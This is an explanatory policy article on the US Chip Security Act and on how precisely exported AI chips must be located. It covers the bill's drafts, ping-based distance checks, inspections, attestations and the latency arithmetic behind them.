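# How precisely AI chips must be located, and what location checks reveal about their users

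## What AI chip location checks are and who proposes them

An AI chip location check tests whether an exported AI chip is still where its exporter and the government think it is. An AI chip here means a data-centre processor that companies use to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs). Some checks are technical. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Other checks depend on people. An inspector visits the data centre, or a company signs a statement that it can account for all its chips.

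The main US proposal to make such checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and were still negotiating in November 2026. It is meant to stop chip smuggling, especially to China.

Location checks differ in granularity, which is the size of the area to which they narrow a chip's position. A check might establish only that a chip is outside China, or it might identify the country, city or building. A building-level check would detect a move across town that a country-level check would miss. It would also show whoever keeps the records how many chips each company runs at each address.

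### Licences, places and users

An exporter of advanced AI chips generally needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. Applications carry no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the bill *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). An application states where the chips will go and who will use them, so a chip can be legal in one data centre but illegal in another. Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. It can happen within one foreign country, because export law also covers "in-country transfers", in which a chip changes hands without crossing a border.

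Several companies can stand between the factory that makes an AI chip and the person who uses it. A chip designer such as Nvidia designs the chip and pays a contract manufacturer to make it. A server builder such as Super Micro installs chips in servers. A reseller may buy those servers and sell them on, sometimes to another reseller. The operator runs the server or data centre where the chip ends up, and the operator's customers use the chip, often remotely and from another country. To export lawyers, the end user is the party that finally receives and uses the goods. That may well be the operator, and a customer who rents an hour of computing time does not necessarily count as an end user.

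BIS reviews the paperwork before a chip is shipped but has little means of seeing where the chip goes afterwards. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats smuggling as large enough to undermine the export controls and presents location verification as a way for regulators to find out where chips are. A week before the House took up the bill, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. If the allegation is true, somebody expected an inspector to count boxes and read labels.

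### What a technical check consists of

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, uses a trusted machine at a known place, called a landmark server. The landmark sends the chip a message and measures the round-trip time until the chip's reply arrives. This time limits how far away the chip can be, which places it within a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

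The timing shows only that something nearby replied. To show that it was the right chip, the chip has to sign its reply with a key that the manufacturer placed inside it, and a chip registry has to link that key to the chip's identifier, owner and approved location.

A regulator can then use the same measurements for different checks. An exclusion check only has to show that the chip is outside restricted countries. A short enough round-trip time to a landmark in Singapore may show this without revealing which building the chip is in, or even whether it is in Singapore or nearby in Malaysia. Confirming that the chip is in the one data centre named on the licence requires a much more precise measurement or additional evidence.

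### From "where is it?" to "has it gone to China?"

The Chip Security Act has changed considerably since its introduction, including in how precisely it would require chips to be located. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and seven colleagues from both parties introduced the companion bill, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447. Two redrafts followed that summer, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) in July and a version for the annual defence bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), in August. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text on 26 March 2026. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a softer version for the next defence bill, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print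 119–33* (2026).

The bill defines the chips it covers by export classification numbers, the codes BIS assigns to controlled goods. The May 2025 text covers chips under 3A090 and 3A001.z and computers under 4A090 and 4A003.z, so it applies to finished servers as well as bare chips. The later drafts narrow this to data-centre products. The June 2026 amendment expressly excludes central processing units, network switch chips and anything its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres.

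The versions of the bill differ in what Commerce must require of those chips. The May 2025 version would have required exporters to fit each chip with mechanisms that "implement location verification" before it left the country. The committee's March 2026 text instead requires a mechanism that enables reliable verification of whether the chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern", to the maximum extent practicable. Rehman (2026) reproduces this requirement in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the operative clauses at length but whose author disclaims any legal training. The June amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce adds.

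| | May 2025 bill | July and August 2025 drafts | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Verify location | Show whether the chip went illegally to a destination of concern | The same, as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
| When Commerce must require it | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year | One year |
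| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information of a wrong licensed location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not gone to a destination of concern, including cases of tampering | The same, if Commerce chooses to require reports |

None of these duties specifies how precise a check must be. Congress has proposed neither a radius in kilometres nor a rule that a check must identify the city or site. The closest thing to a standard is a requirement for "significant confidence", but what must be shown with that confidence has changed. In the July and August 2025 drafts, a mechanism outside the listed types had to achieve "geolocation verification with significant confidence". By June 2026, it had to show with significant confidence that the chip had not gone illegally to a destination of concern. An exclusion check could satisfy the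 newer wording, whereas a regulator could reasonably have asked for an actual position under the older wording.

The reporting duty has shifted in the same direction. Suppose BIS licenses a shipment for one operator in Kuala Lumpur and the chips turn up with a different operator in Johor, also in Malaysia. Under the May 2025 bill, either the wrong location or the wrong user would have required a licence holder who learned of the move to report it. Under the committee's text, neither fact alone requires a report. The duty depends instead on whether the mechanism can confirm that the chips have not gone to a country of concern, and Malaysia is not one. The move may still breach the export licence, and BIS could still punish it under existing law.

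The committee's trigger is also wider in another respect. The 2025 versions applied when a licence holder obtained "credible information" of a problem, so an exporter who received no such information did not have to report. The 2026 wording applies when the mechanism fails to confirm that there is no problem, once the responsible party has had reasonable time to verify or repair it. A chip that stops responding could therefore become reportable without any sign of smuggling. It is less clear who would have to file the report. The 2025 texts put the duty on licence holders, but the clause that Rehman quotes does not specify who must report, and under the June amendment Commerce would ask the public which categories of person to include.

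### The optional registry, and confidentiality

Under those clauses, the basic check seems to require only proof of the country a chip is in. But every version of the bill with an enforcement section also allows Commerce to verify the ownership and location of an exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate", and to keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. Rehman notes that this record is optional in the committee's text too, and would prefer it to be mandatory because it could later help verify an international treaty.

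The record provision doesn't define "location," which could mean a country or a rack. The drafters seem to have been unsure what they were asking for, since the August 2025 U.S. House draft still contains a bracketed question, "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The registry could therefore put precise location data in government files even if the check itself never narrows a chip's location beyond a country.

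More people might also have to supply that data. In 2025 the requirement applied to licence holders, but the June 2026 amendment extends it to anyone involved in a covered chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export. CBO found that the committee's text puts a similar duty on companies that need no licence themselves but help to produce, sell or transfer the chips. It expected the information to be readily available to them and the cost to stay below $214 million, the threshold above which the duty would count as a major burden on business.

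The bill does little to protect all this information. The May 2025 text instructs Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality", and the later drafts mention mitigating confidentiality and cybersecurity risk. These provisions apply only to the enhanced mechanisms that Commerce may add later, not to the first round of checks or the registry.

### Deadlines and limits

The first deadline doubled from 180 days to one year between May and July 2025. The original bill also gave Commerce a year to assess additional mechanisms, then required it to mandate any it judged appropriate within two more years. The committee's text allows up to two years for that assessment and another two for Commerce to impose the improvements, but no longer requires it to do so. Rehman adds these up to about four years in the worst case, and suspects lobbying by the chip industry. Commerce could act sooner. Under the June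 amendment, Commerce would first conduct a study and report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and make them final within a year.

Between May and August 2025, the drafters also dropped two of the more intrusive subjects from the assessment: "workload verification methods", which would check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter how a chip works after someone has acquired it illicitly.

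The bill forbids less than its supporters and critics might assume. Drafts from before and after the committee vote include a rule of construction that covers kill switches, geofencing (software that stops a chip from working outside an approved area), mechanisms that undermine a chip's security, and location checks that need new hardware. It also spares companies that fabricate chips without designing them. Under the June 2026 wording, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require these things. This means the act can't be read as an order to build a kill switch, but it doesn't ban one or change Commerce's other powers.

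The June amendment also lets Commerce vary the mechanism by region and by company, so an operator in one country might face ping-based checks while a competitor elsewhere signs a form. Commerce can waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and several other conditions hold.

### Three routes to compliance

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three ways to satisfy the bill as drafted: facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based location signals. Rehman reads the committee's text as requiring only one of these, with Commerce deciding which. The definition also allows any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing. These methods differ greatly in what they reveal about chip users.

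The bill describes an inspection as a periodic on-site audit or inventory at the end user's approved destination. This is the most precise kind of location check, because the auditor is in the building. It can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. Rehman's main objection is that the inspections are periodic, since an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can rearrange the premises first. The alleged dummy servers give this objection some support.

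A company attestation is a statement that all the chips are accounted for. The June 2026 U.S. House amendment accepts one from a company with headquarters in the United States, from its subsidiary, or from another entity that Commerce considers reliable. An American company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. This suits a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. A foreign operator that buys its chips outright would need Commerce to consider it reliable. The 2025 drafts, which called these statements "certifications", had no such option for foreign companies.

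The ping-based option is the landmark-server method, run through secure software or firmware. Newsroom America calls it the toughest of the three options, and it is the only one that gets its evidence from the chip itself. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already runs on customers' machines and gathers telemetry (data about a chip's health, settings and activity).

The word "attestation" has two meanings here. To engineers, it is a cryptographic statement, signed with a key held in the chip, that proves the chip's identity or the state of its software. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without relying on anyone's honesty. In the bill, an attestation is a company's word, with no cryptography involved. CBO calls this a "legal attestation", which is clearer. A company that attests falsely faces a penalty only if someone discovers the falsehood.

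A cryptographic attestation can prove that a particular H100 signed a message, but not where the chip was. Outsiders cannot remotely test a company attestation, though it can cover ten thousand chips in a named building. A ping-based check needs the cryptographic kind, since otherwise any machine near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Nvidia chips support cryptographic attestation, but the bill's attestation route refers to the company kind, so this support does not mean that the chips already meet it.

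### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Bill Huizenga's office, in *UNANIMOUS*, gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill aims to provide confidence that exported chips do not reach the Chinese military. CBO estimated that the bill would cost $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten additional staff at BIS to write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. These tasks do not include inspecting data centres, so the estimate seems to assume that companies will do the checking.

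Since then the bill's fate has depended on the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which nearly always passes. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In August three conservative groups, including American Compass, had written to House leaders asking them to keep stronger chip controls in the final act. Semafor, which first reported the letter, noted that the White House opposed the Chip Security Act and two related bills. That opposition is a little at odds with its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips.

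The chip industry has questioned whether location tracking is feasible, in addition to raising concerns about trust and lost sales. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that of course they could do it, according to his account in Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account is weaker evidence than a public demonstration, though it would be odd to invent a claim that Nvidia could simply deny.

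On 13 November 2026, the bill was still one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the Senate's NDAA. Five days later, Rehman described it as under negotiation, with the final text due in December. If it passes that month with the one-year deadline intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to require the first checks.

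## Choosing how precise the answer must be

The Chip Security Act's prospects seem to have improved on 3 December 2026. That day Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for chip-control measures that committee members want in the defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). If the Chip Security Act passes in roughly its current form, the Commerce Department will have to decide how precisely chips must be located, because the bill doesn't specify it.

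How precise the answer must be depends on what Commerce wants to know. Placing a chip within 500 km of São Paulo is more than precise enough to show that it isn't in China, but can't show which building it is in. Brass and Aarne list possible uses of location checks in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They say that knowing the country is enough for some of these uses, but that finding large clusters of chips becomes impractical if the area is wider than several kilometres. The table below orders the uses roughly by the precision they require.

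| Question | Area to which the check must narrow the chip | What a regulator could do with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip outside restricted countries? | Any area that touches no restricted territory, even if it spans several permitted countries | Clear the chip, or investigate if the check cannot clear it |
| Is it in the licensed country? | An area wholly inside that country | Detect re-export to any other country |
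| Is it at the registered site? | One building or campus | Detect an unapproved transfer within the country |
| Has it moved? | No particular area, but the check needs an earlier reading for comparison | Ask the owner for an explanation, or send an inspector |
| Is it part of a large cluster? | A few kilometres, for every chip in the area | Estimate how much computing power sits in one place |

### Ruling out restricted countries

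IAPS illustrates the exclusion check with a Japanese company that installs a chip in central Tokyo, where the nearest landmark server is in Osaka. Using real response times between data centres in the two cities, IAPS calculates that the chip can be at most 933 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius around Osaka covers most of Japan and no part of China, so the chip passes, although the check doesn't show that the chip is in Tokyo.

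In a second version, the company resells the chip to a Chinese buyer, who installs it in Shanghai. The replies now take longer, so the limit grows to 4,848 km. Japan and China both lie within that distance, so the chip could be in either country. This doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but it gives an investigator a reason to ask questions.

The smaller circle does include part of North Korea. IAPS sets this aside because North Korea's internet connections are so poor that a chip there could hardly respond to Osaka in time. That is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about networks as well as on distance. Each country that Commerce adds to the list of restricted countries can also shrink the permissible circle for nearby data centres, even if no chip has moved.

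The wording of the pass condition matters as much as the distance. A regulator could ask whether the whole area where the chip could be lies outside restricted territory, or whether that area includes the chip's registered address. An operator can always make the area larger by slowing the chip's replies. This can make the chip fail the first test, but it helps the chip pass the second, because a larger area is more likely to include the registered address. Under the second test, an operator with a chip in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic, could slow its replies and keep claiming it was in the Polish city of Gdansk.

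### Why one worldwide tolerance fails

Suppose that the rule everywhere is to place a chip within 300 km, and that each data centre has a landmark in its own city. A location check could then show that a chip in Seoul was not in China, because the nearest Chinese territory is about 350 km away. But a check that only just met the standard could not show that a chip in Gdansk was outside Russia, because the Russian city of Kaliningrad is about 100 km away and the exclave's border is closer still.

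IAPS gives a third pair of cities, Singapore and Kuala Lumpur, which are about 300 km apart. Neither is in a restricted country, and both are more than 1,000 km from China. A very loose check could therefore rule out China for a chip in either city. Distinguishing between the two cities matters only if a licence names Singapore and the regulator wants to know that the chip is not in Malaysia.

A single worldwide precision requirement therefore can't suit every location. One loose enough for Brazil would be useless in Gdansk. Applying Gdansk's tighter requirement in Brazil would take a dense network of landmarks where a handful would be enough, and chips that are where their owners say they are would fail the check whenever their replies took an indirect route.

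IAPS offers a rule of thumb that adapts to geography. A location *L* is "in-coverage" if

$$\min \lVert L - R \rVert > D$$

where *R* is any restricted location and *D* is the greatest distance that the response time allows. If *L* is the landmark, this means that the circle around it must not reach restricted territory.

The rule also shows how much error a given data centre can afford. Let *x* be the chip's true distance from the landmark and *b* its distance from the nearest restricted territory. The landmark can be at most *x* + *b* from that territory, so the chip can pass only if *D* is less than *x* + *b*, or

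$$D - x < b$$

The check can overstate the chip's distance from the landmark, as long as the error is smaller than the chip's distance from the nearest restricted territory. That limit is less than 100 km in Gdansk. If China is the only concern, it is about 350 km in Seoul and more than 1,000 km in Kuala Lumpur. Using more landmarks makes it more likely that one of them gives an accurate enough reading, but at least one reading must still be within the limit.

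A regulation could make this a standard, for example by setting the permitted error at half the distance from the registered site to the nearest restricted territory. Commerce would probably have the authority to set one, since the June 2026 U.S. House amendment lists the risk of diversion as one ground for varying the mechanism between regions.

Such a standard would also be cheaper. For exclusion checks, IAPS expects that North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe would each need only several landmark servers. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, one landmark might cover only a single large city or subregion. IAPS puts the world total at several dozen at most. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research that achieved good accuracy worldwide with fewer than five hundred. The two figures rest on different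 assumptions, but they suggest that uniform precision could need several times as many servers.

### Confirming the licensed country

The size and shape of the licensed country affect how hard it is to confirm that a chip is there. For a data centre in the middle of Australia, an error of several hundred kilometres would still place the chip in the right country. Singapore is about 50 km long, and a causeway of about one kilometre joins it to the Malaysian state of Johor, so a check would have to be almost as precise as a site check to show whether a chip was in Singapore or Johor.

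In January 2025, BIS created the National Validated End User authorisation for trusted data-centre operators. Applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had not left the intended destination country, and BIS named delay-based checks as a way to do this, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The policy memo *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance* notes that BIS has since rescinded the wider framework containing that condition. The current bill's test, whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, is easier to meet.

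A regulator could also check which country a chip is in without timing any signals. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The deadline roughly limits how far away a chip can be. That limit may be too loose, since a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours, but a smuggler would have to retrieve the right chip and get it through customs every time BIS asked. Avellar and Grunewald would also require owners to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

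### The registered site, movement and clusters

Timing alone can rarely confirm which building a chip is in. IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, and that they might pinpoint a data centre only with many landmarks around each area of interest. A coarse measurement can still disprove a registered address. For example, a chip registered in Toronto must be somewhere else if it answers a landmark in Johannesburg within a few milliseconds.

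To confirm the address, an inspector usually has to go there. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send a rack map and a list of serial numbers in advance, and that the inspector then check a random sample of chips and test whether the machines work. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the replicas carried serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Because people can forge serial numbers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger test, which is to power on a chip and verify its identity cryptographically.

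It is possible to detect that a chip has moved without knowing where it is. If its response time to the same landmark has been steady for months and then jumps, someone may have moved it. IAPS cautions that a change in the data centre's connections could also cause a jump, so a jump justifies little more than asking the owner about it.

Neighbouring machines can also check on one another. Mark Tehranipoor, a University of Florida professor and co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes such a system in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The machines regularly ping each other, and a machine that is moved away from the group soon detects the change. The system shows that the machines are together without revealing where they are. Tehranipoor acknowledges that a smuggler could defeat it by moving the whole group.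 A bigger weakness is that it misses chips diverted before installation, because they never had neighbours or a normal response time to compare against.

Finding clusters is the use furthest from export control. IAPS describes a regulator who wants to know where someone may be training a large AI model, and roughly how large the model could be. Its example is the reporting threshold in the US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typically used for training, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

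A country-level check cannot find such a cluster. If the regulator knows only that 100,000 chips are within 80 km of Johor Bahru, they could belong to one company or to twenty operators on both sides of the causeway. The regulator would need every chip's position to within a few kilometres, including chips that nobody suspects of having moved. The Chip Security Act does not require such a search.

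### What proponents say is enough

Supporters of location checks mostly ask for far less precision than it would take to identify a building. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from the campaign arm of the Center for AI Safety, says that ping-based checks locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), and that verifying a chip stays within that radius is a reasonable measure to protect national security. An implementation proposal that builds on the IAPS work and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors and says that the system needs a precision of "tens to low hundreds of kilometers".

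Both figures would suffice in most of the world to show that a chip is not in China, but they work less well as a general standard. A circle with a radius of 80 km covers about 20,000 square kilometres, more than 25 times the area of Singapore. Centred on Gdansk, it stops short of the city of Kaliningrad but may already cross the exclave's border. A circle of the same size centred on Seoul reaches well into North Korea, which is about 50 km away. An error in the low hundreds of kilometres would be too large in both cities.

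To deal with the border problem, the implementation proposal calls for especially dense landmarks near the Taiwan–China and South Korea–North Korea borders, and suggests that data centres close to a restricted country could add an antenna for authenticated satellite signals. It is less clear about what the check must prove. One passage says the aim is to confirm that chips remain in "permitted countries", which is an exclusion check. Another says it is to determine whether a chip remains within "its permitted country", which would require much greater precision for Singapore.

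The proposal also supports its case with a median error of under 100 km, but half the estimates were off by more than the median. Commerce would need to know how large the worst errors are, because they determine how many honest operators it wrongly suspects and how many smuggled chips it clears.

### Is the country enough to find moved chips?

The best argument for country-level precision is that the smuggling Congress worries about ends in China. CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips there in 2024. A check that reliably rules out China addresses that problem and discloses less about operators than any finer check would.

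Earlier drafts of the law support site-level checks. The original U.S. Senate bill tied its reporting duty to the location named in the licence application. *The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper that supports the bill, describes the duty slightly more broadly, as also covering a change in a chip's location. If a licence names a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, proof that the chip is somewhere in Malaysia doesn't show that it is at that data centre.

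Resale within a permitted country can also be the first step in moving chips to China. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that maps illicit networks, lists transshipment through Southeast Asia as one of the active routes by which restricted Nvidia chips reach Chinese buyers. A regulator who notices the resale might stop the chips from being sold on to China.

How much earlier a site check gives warning than a country check depends on what happens to the chips between leaving the site and reaching another country. Suppose an operator in Kuala Lumpur sells a thousand licensed chips to a reseller in Johor. Once the chips are unplugged and crated, they answer no pings, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that delay-based checks reveal little during shipping and storage. If the reseller sends the crates straight to Shenzhen, a site check gives no earlier warning than a country check. Under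 either, the first sign of trouble is that the chips have stopped replying, and the speed of the response depends on how often they must report and how soon somebody acts when they don't.

The site check becomes useful if the reseller switches the chips on in Johor, because a country check would pass them indefinitely, while a site check would show that they were at the wrong address. This would expose an unauthorised operator, and it might expose a smuggler who runs the chips in Malaysia for a few months to build up a clean record. It would not expose a legitimate operator who rents the chips to a Chinese company over the internet, since the chips never leave the approved building. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more generally that a chip's location is meaningful only in context.

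Site-level evidence can also be precise and wrong, as with the alleged Super Micro replicas. Replicas cannot sign a reply with the keys in the missing chips, so a country-level check that required signed replies would probably have exposed the substitution, even though it is far less precise than a visit to the building.

For these reasons it makes sense to run the coarse check on every chip and reserve the site check for a few. Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay-based checks continuously and adding video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. CSET's *Export Controls* page summarises a cost-benefit comparison that also favoured a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Some of those inspections should be random, since chips that are in the right country but at the wrong site will never trigger a country-level alarm.

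BIS already collects site-level records from operators of Data Center Validated End Users, which are data centres it has approved in advance so that exporters can supply them without a separate licence for each shipment. These operators must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Ordinary recordkeeping rules do not require such logs. For other buyers, BIS has the quantities and end users listed in licence applications and export filings, which show how many chips companies have shipped over time but not how many are in a building today.

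BIS can get site-level information from the logs without measuring distances. But the logs depend on the operator's honesty, and if a chip disappears just after one report, its absence may not appear in them for another six months. More frequent country-level checks could shorten that delay at these data centres without revealing anything new to BIS about the sites. Extending the logs to every licensed buyer would be a bigger step, because it would give BIS a current inventory of data centres whose contents it now knows only from old shipping records.

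## Measuring distance from response time

Landmark servers measure time, so a location check has to convert a precision standard from kilometres to milliseconds. At the speed of light in optical fibre, each millisecond of round-trip time means the chip could be up to 100 km farther away. But much of the round-trip time comes from delays unrelated to distance, which the landmark can't measure separately.

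### From pings to a map

In the implementation proposal that builds on IAPS's work, the operator of the check first installs landmark servers at places it can verify. The landmarks then ping one another, a step called calibration. Because the operator knows how far apart they are, it can use the ping times to work out how long a message usually takes to cover a given distance in that part of the internet.

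To start a check, the chip connects to one landmark, which passes the chip's internet address to other landmarks within range of where the chip is supposed to be. Each landmark sends the chip a series of pings, typically 20, and keeps only the shortest round-trip time. Congestion can only slow a reply, so the shortest time includes the least delay unrelated to distance, and one quick reply is enough to show that the chip is near.

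Each landmark converts its shortest time into a maximum distance, the radius of its circle on the map, and the system finds where the circles overlap. Often one landmark largely determines the size of the overlap, because a circle with a radius of 3,000 km adds little to one with a radius of 200 km. The system then repeats the measurements over hours or days, in case the network was temporarily slow.

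### What a millisecond costs

Light travels through fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. If *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance *D* in kilometres is

$$D = 200 \times \frac{t}{2} = 100t$$

The distance limit calculated from half the round-trip time holds even if the message and the reply took different amounts of time, because together they must cover at least twice the straight-line distance. The calculation uses only the landmark's clock, so the chip doesn't need an accurate one.

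Now suppose that the chip is really *x* km away and that everything except straight-line travel takes *w* milliseconds. Then

$$t = \frac{x}{100} + w, \qquad D = x + 100w$$

Every wasted millisecond therefore costs 100 km of precision, whether a router in Frankfurt wastes it or the chip's own processor does.

This converts the errors an exclusion check can tolerate into allowable delays. For a chip in Gdansk, all routing, queueing and computing must take less than 1 ms. If China is the only concern, the limit is about 3.5 ms in Seoul and more than 10 ms in Kuala Lumpur.

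Routing alone can use up far more than that. A message that IAPS traced from Moscow to its own website in New York went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km to reach a server about 7,500 km away. On a much worse route, between Seoul and Shanghai, the average round trip took about 356 ms. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 ms allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a round trip of over 200 ms does not rule out any location.

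Repeating the pings doesn't correct for an indirect route. Taking the shortest of 20 response times removes most of the queueing delay, but if every message goes through Helsinki, even the shortest time includes that detour.

Computing the reply also takes time. The chip has to sign its answer with the key that identifies it. According to the implementation proposal, most AI chips can't exchange messages with a landmark themselves, so a central processor in the same server has to relay them. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a 2024 blog post, includes a guess that signing takes under a millisecond. A full millisecond would use up Gdansk's entire time budget.

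Some ways of identifying a chip take much longer. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising each chip by small manufacturing differences instead of a stored key. The program takes about 2.9 seconds to run on an Nvidia H200, which is equivalent to 290,000 km at 100 km per millisecond. A landmark could subtract the expected running time, but to keep the error below 100 km, that estimate would have to be accurate to within a millisecond, or about 0.03 per cent. Tee and Happel list a consistent running time among their requirements. Their experiment on 24 H200s tested whether the program could tell the chips apart and did not measure distances.

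The blog post suggests a similar subtraction for signatures. The landmark would time an ordinary ping and then a request for a signed reply. The difference should match the signing time the chipmaker measured in its laboratory, and congestion should mostly cancel out. This might help detect a change, though the landmark would have to trust that the machine answering the ordinary ping was next to the chip.

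An older approach keeps the slow computation out of the timed exchange. In the distance-bounding protocol that Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented in 1993, a device answers a rapid, timed series of one-bit challenges, which takes almost no computing, and signs a record of the exchange afterwards.

### Tokyo, Shanghai and the speed of light

The Tokyo and Shanghai examples from the previous section show how much depends on the assumed speed. IAPS took average ping times between real data centres and halved them to get one-way times. From Tokyo to the landmark in Osaka, a message took 4.665 ms:

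$$4.665 \times 200 = 933 \text{ km}$$

From Shanghai to Osaka it took 24.24 ms:

$$24.24 \times 200 = 4{,}848 \text{ km}$$

Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka, so the check overstated the distance by more than 500 km. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, and the check overstated that distance by nearly 3,500 km. Both errors arose because the messages took longer than straight-line travel would, by about 5 ms per round trip for Tokyo and 35 ms for Shanghai.

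The chip in Tokyo narrowly passes, because its 933 km circle ends about 25 km short of China, near the point where China, Russia and North Korea meet. A round trip a quarter of a millisecond longer would have extended the circle into China. The circle already reaches the Russian coast east of Vladivostok, so a check that also had to exclude Russia could not clear this chip. Installing a landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, since even a slow 3 ms reply within the city would show that the chip is within 300 km of the landmark.

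The speed of light in fibre is not the fastest that a signal can travel. Radio signals move through air at almost the vacuum speed of about 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious regulator might not want to assume that every link is made of glass. At the vacuum speed, the Tokyo reply gives

$$4.665 \times 300 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ km}$$

This circle extends about 40 km past Shanghai, so the check can no longer rule out China, even though the chip and its reply are the same.

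| Assumed speed | Maximum distance from Osaka | Could the chip be in Shanghai, about 1,360 km from Osaka? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 200 km per ms | 933 km | No | Outside China |
| Vacuum, 300 km per ms | 1,400 km | Yes | China not ruled out |

Such a quick reply would be very hard to get from Shanghai, because the signal would have to cross the sea in an almost straight line at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, leaving about a quarter of a millisecond for everything else. The internet route that IAPS used took five times as long as the reply from Tokyo. So nobody can beat a limit based on the vacuum speed, but a check that uses it will fail to clear some chips that are almost certainly in the right place. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS suspected that such a check would fail to clear chips whose locations were reported truthfully quite often, perhaps more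 than half the time.

A regulator can use different constants for different purposes. A chip that passes at the vacuum speed needs no further argument. If it passes only at the fibre speed, the result depends on an assumption about cables, which seems reasonable for a chip in Tokyo but less so for one just across a border from restricted territory. Any rule should name its constant, because "within 500 km" allows a round trip of up to 5 ms at the fibre speed but only 3.3 ms at the vacuum speed.

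### A landmark in Singapore

Suppose a landmark in downtown Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 2 ms. The chip is then within 200 km. Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is roughly 2,000 km away, so the chip is clearly not there. Even a 13 ms reply would rule out Hainan at either speed.

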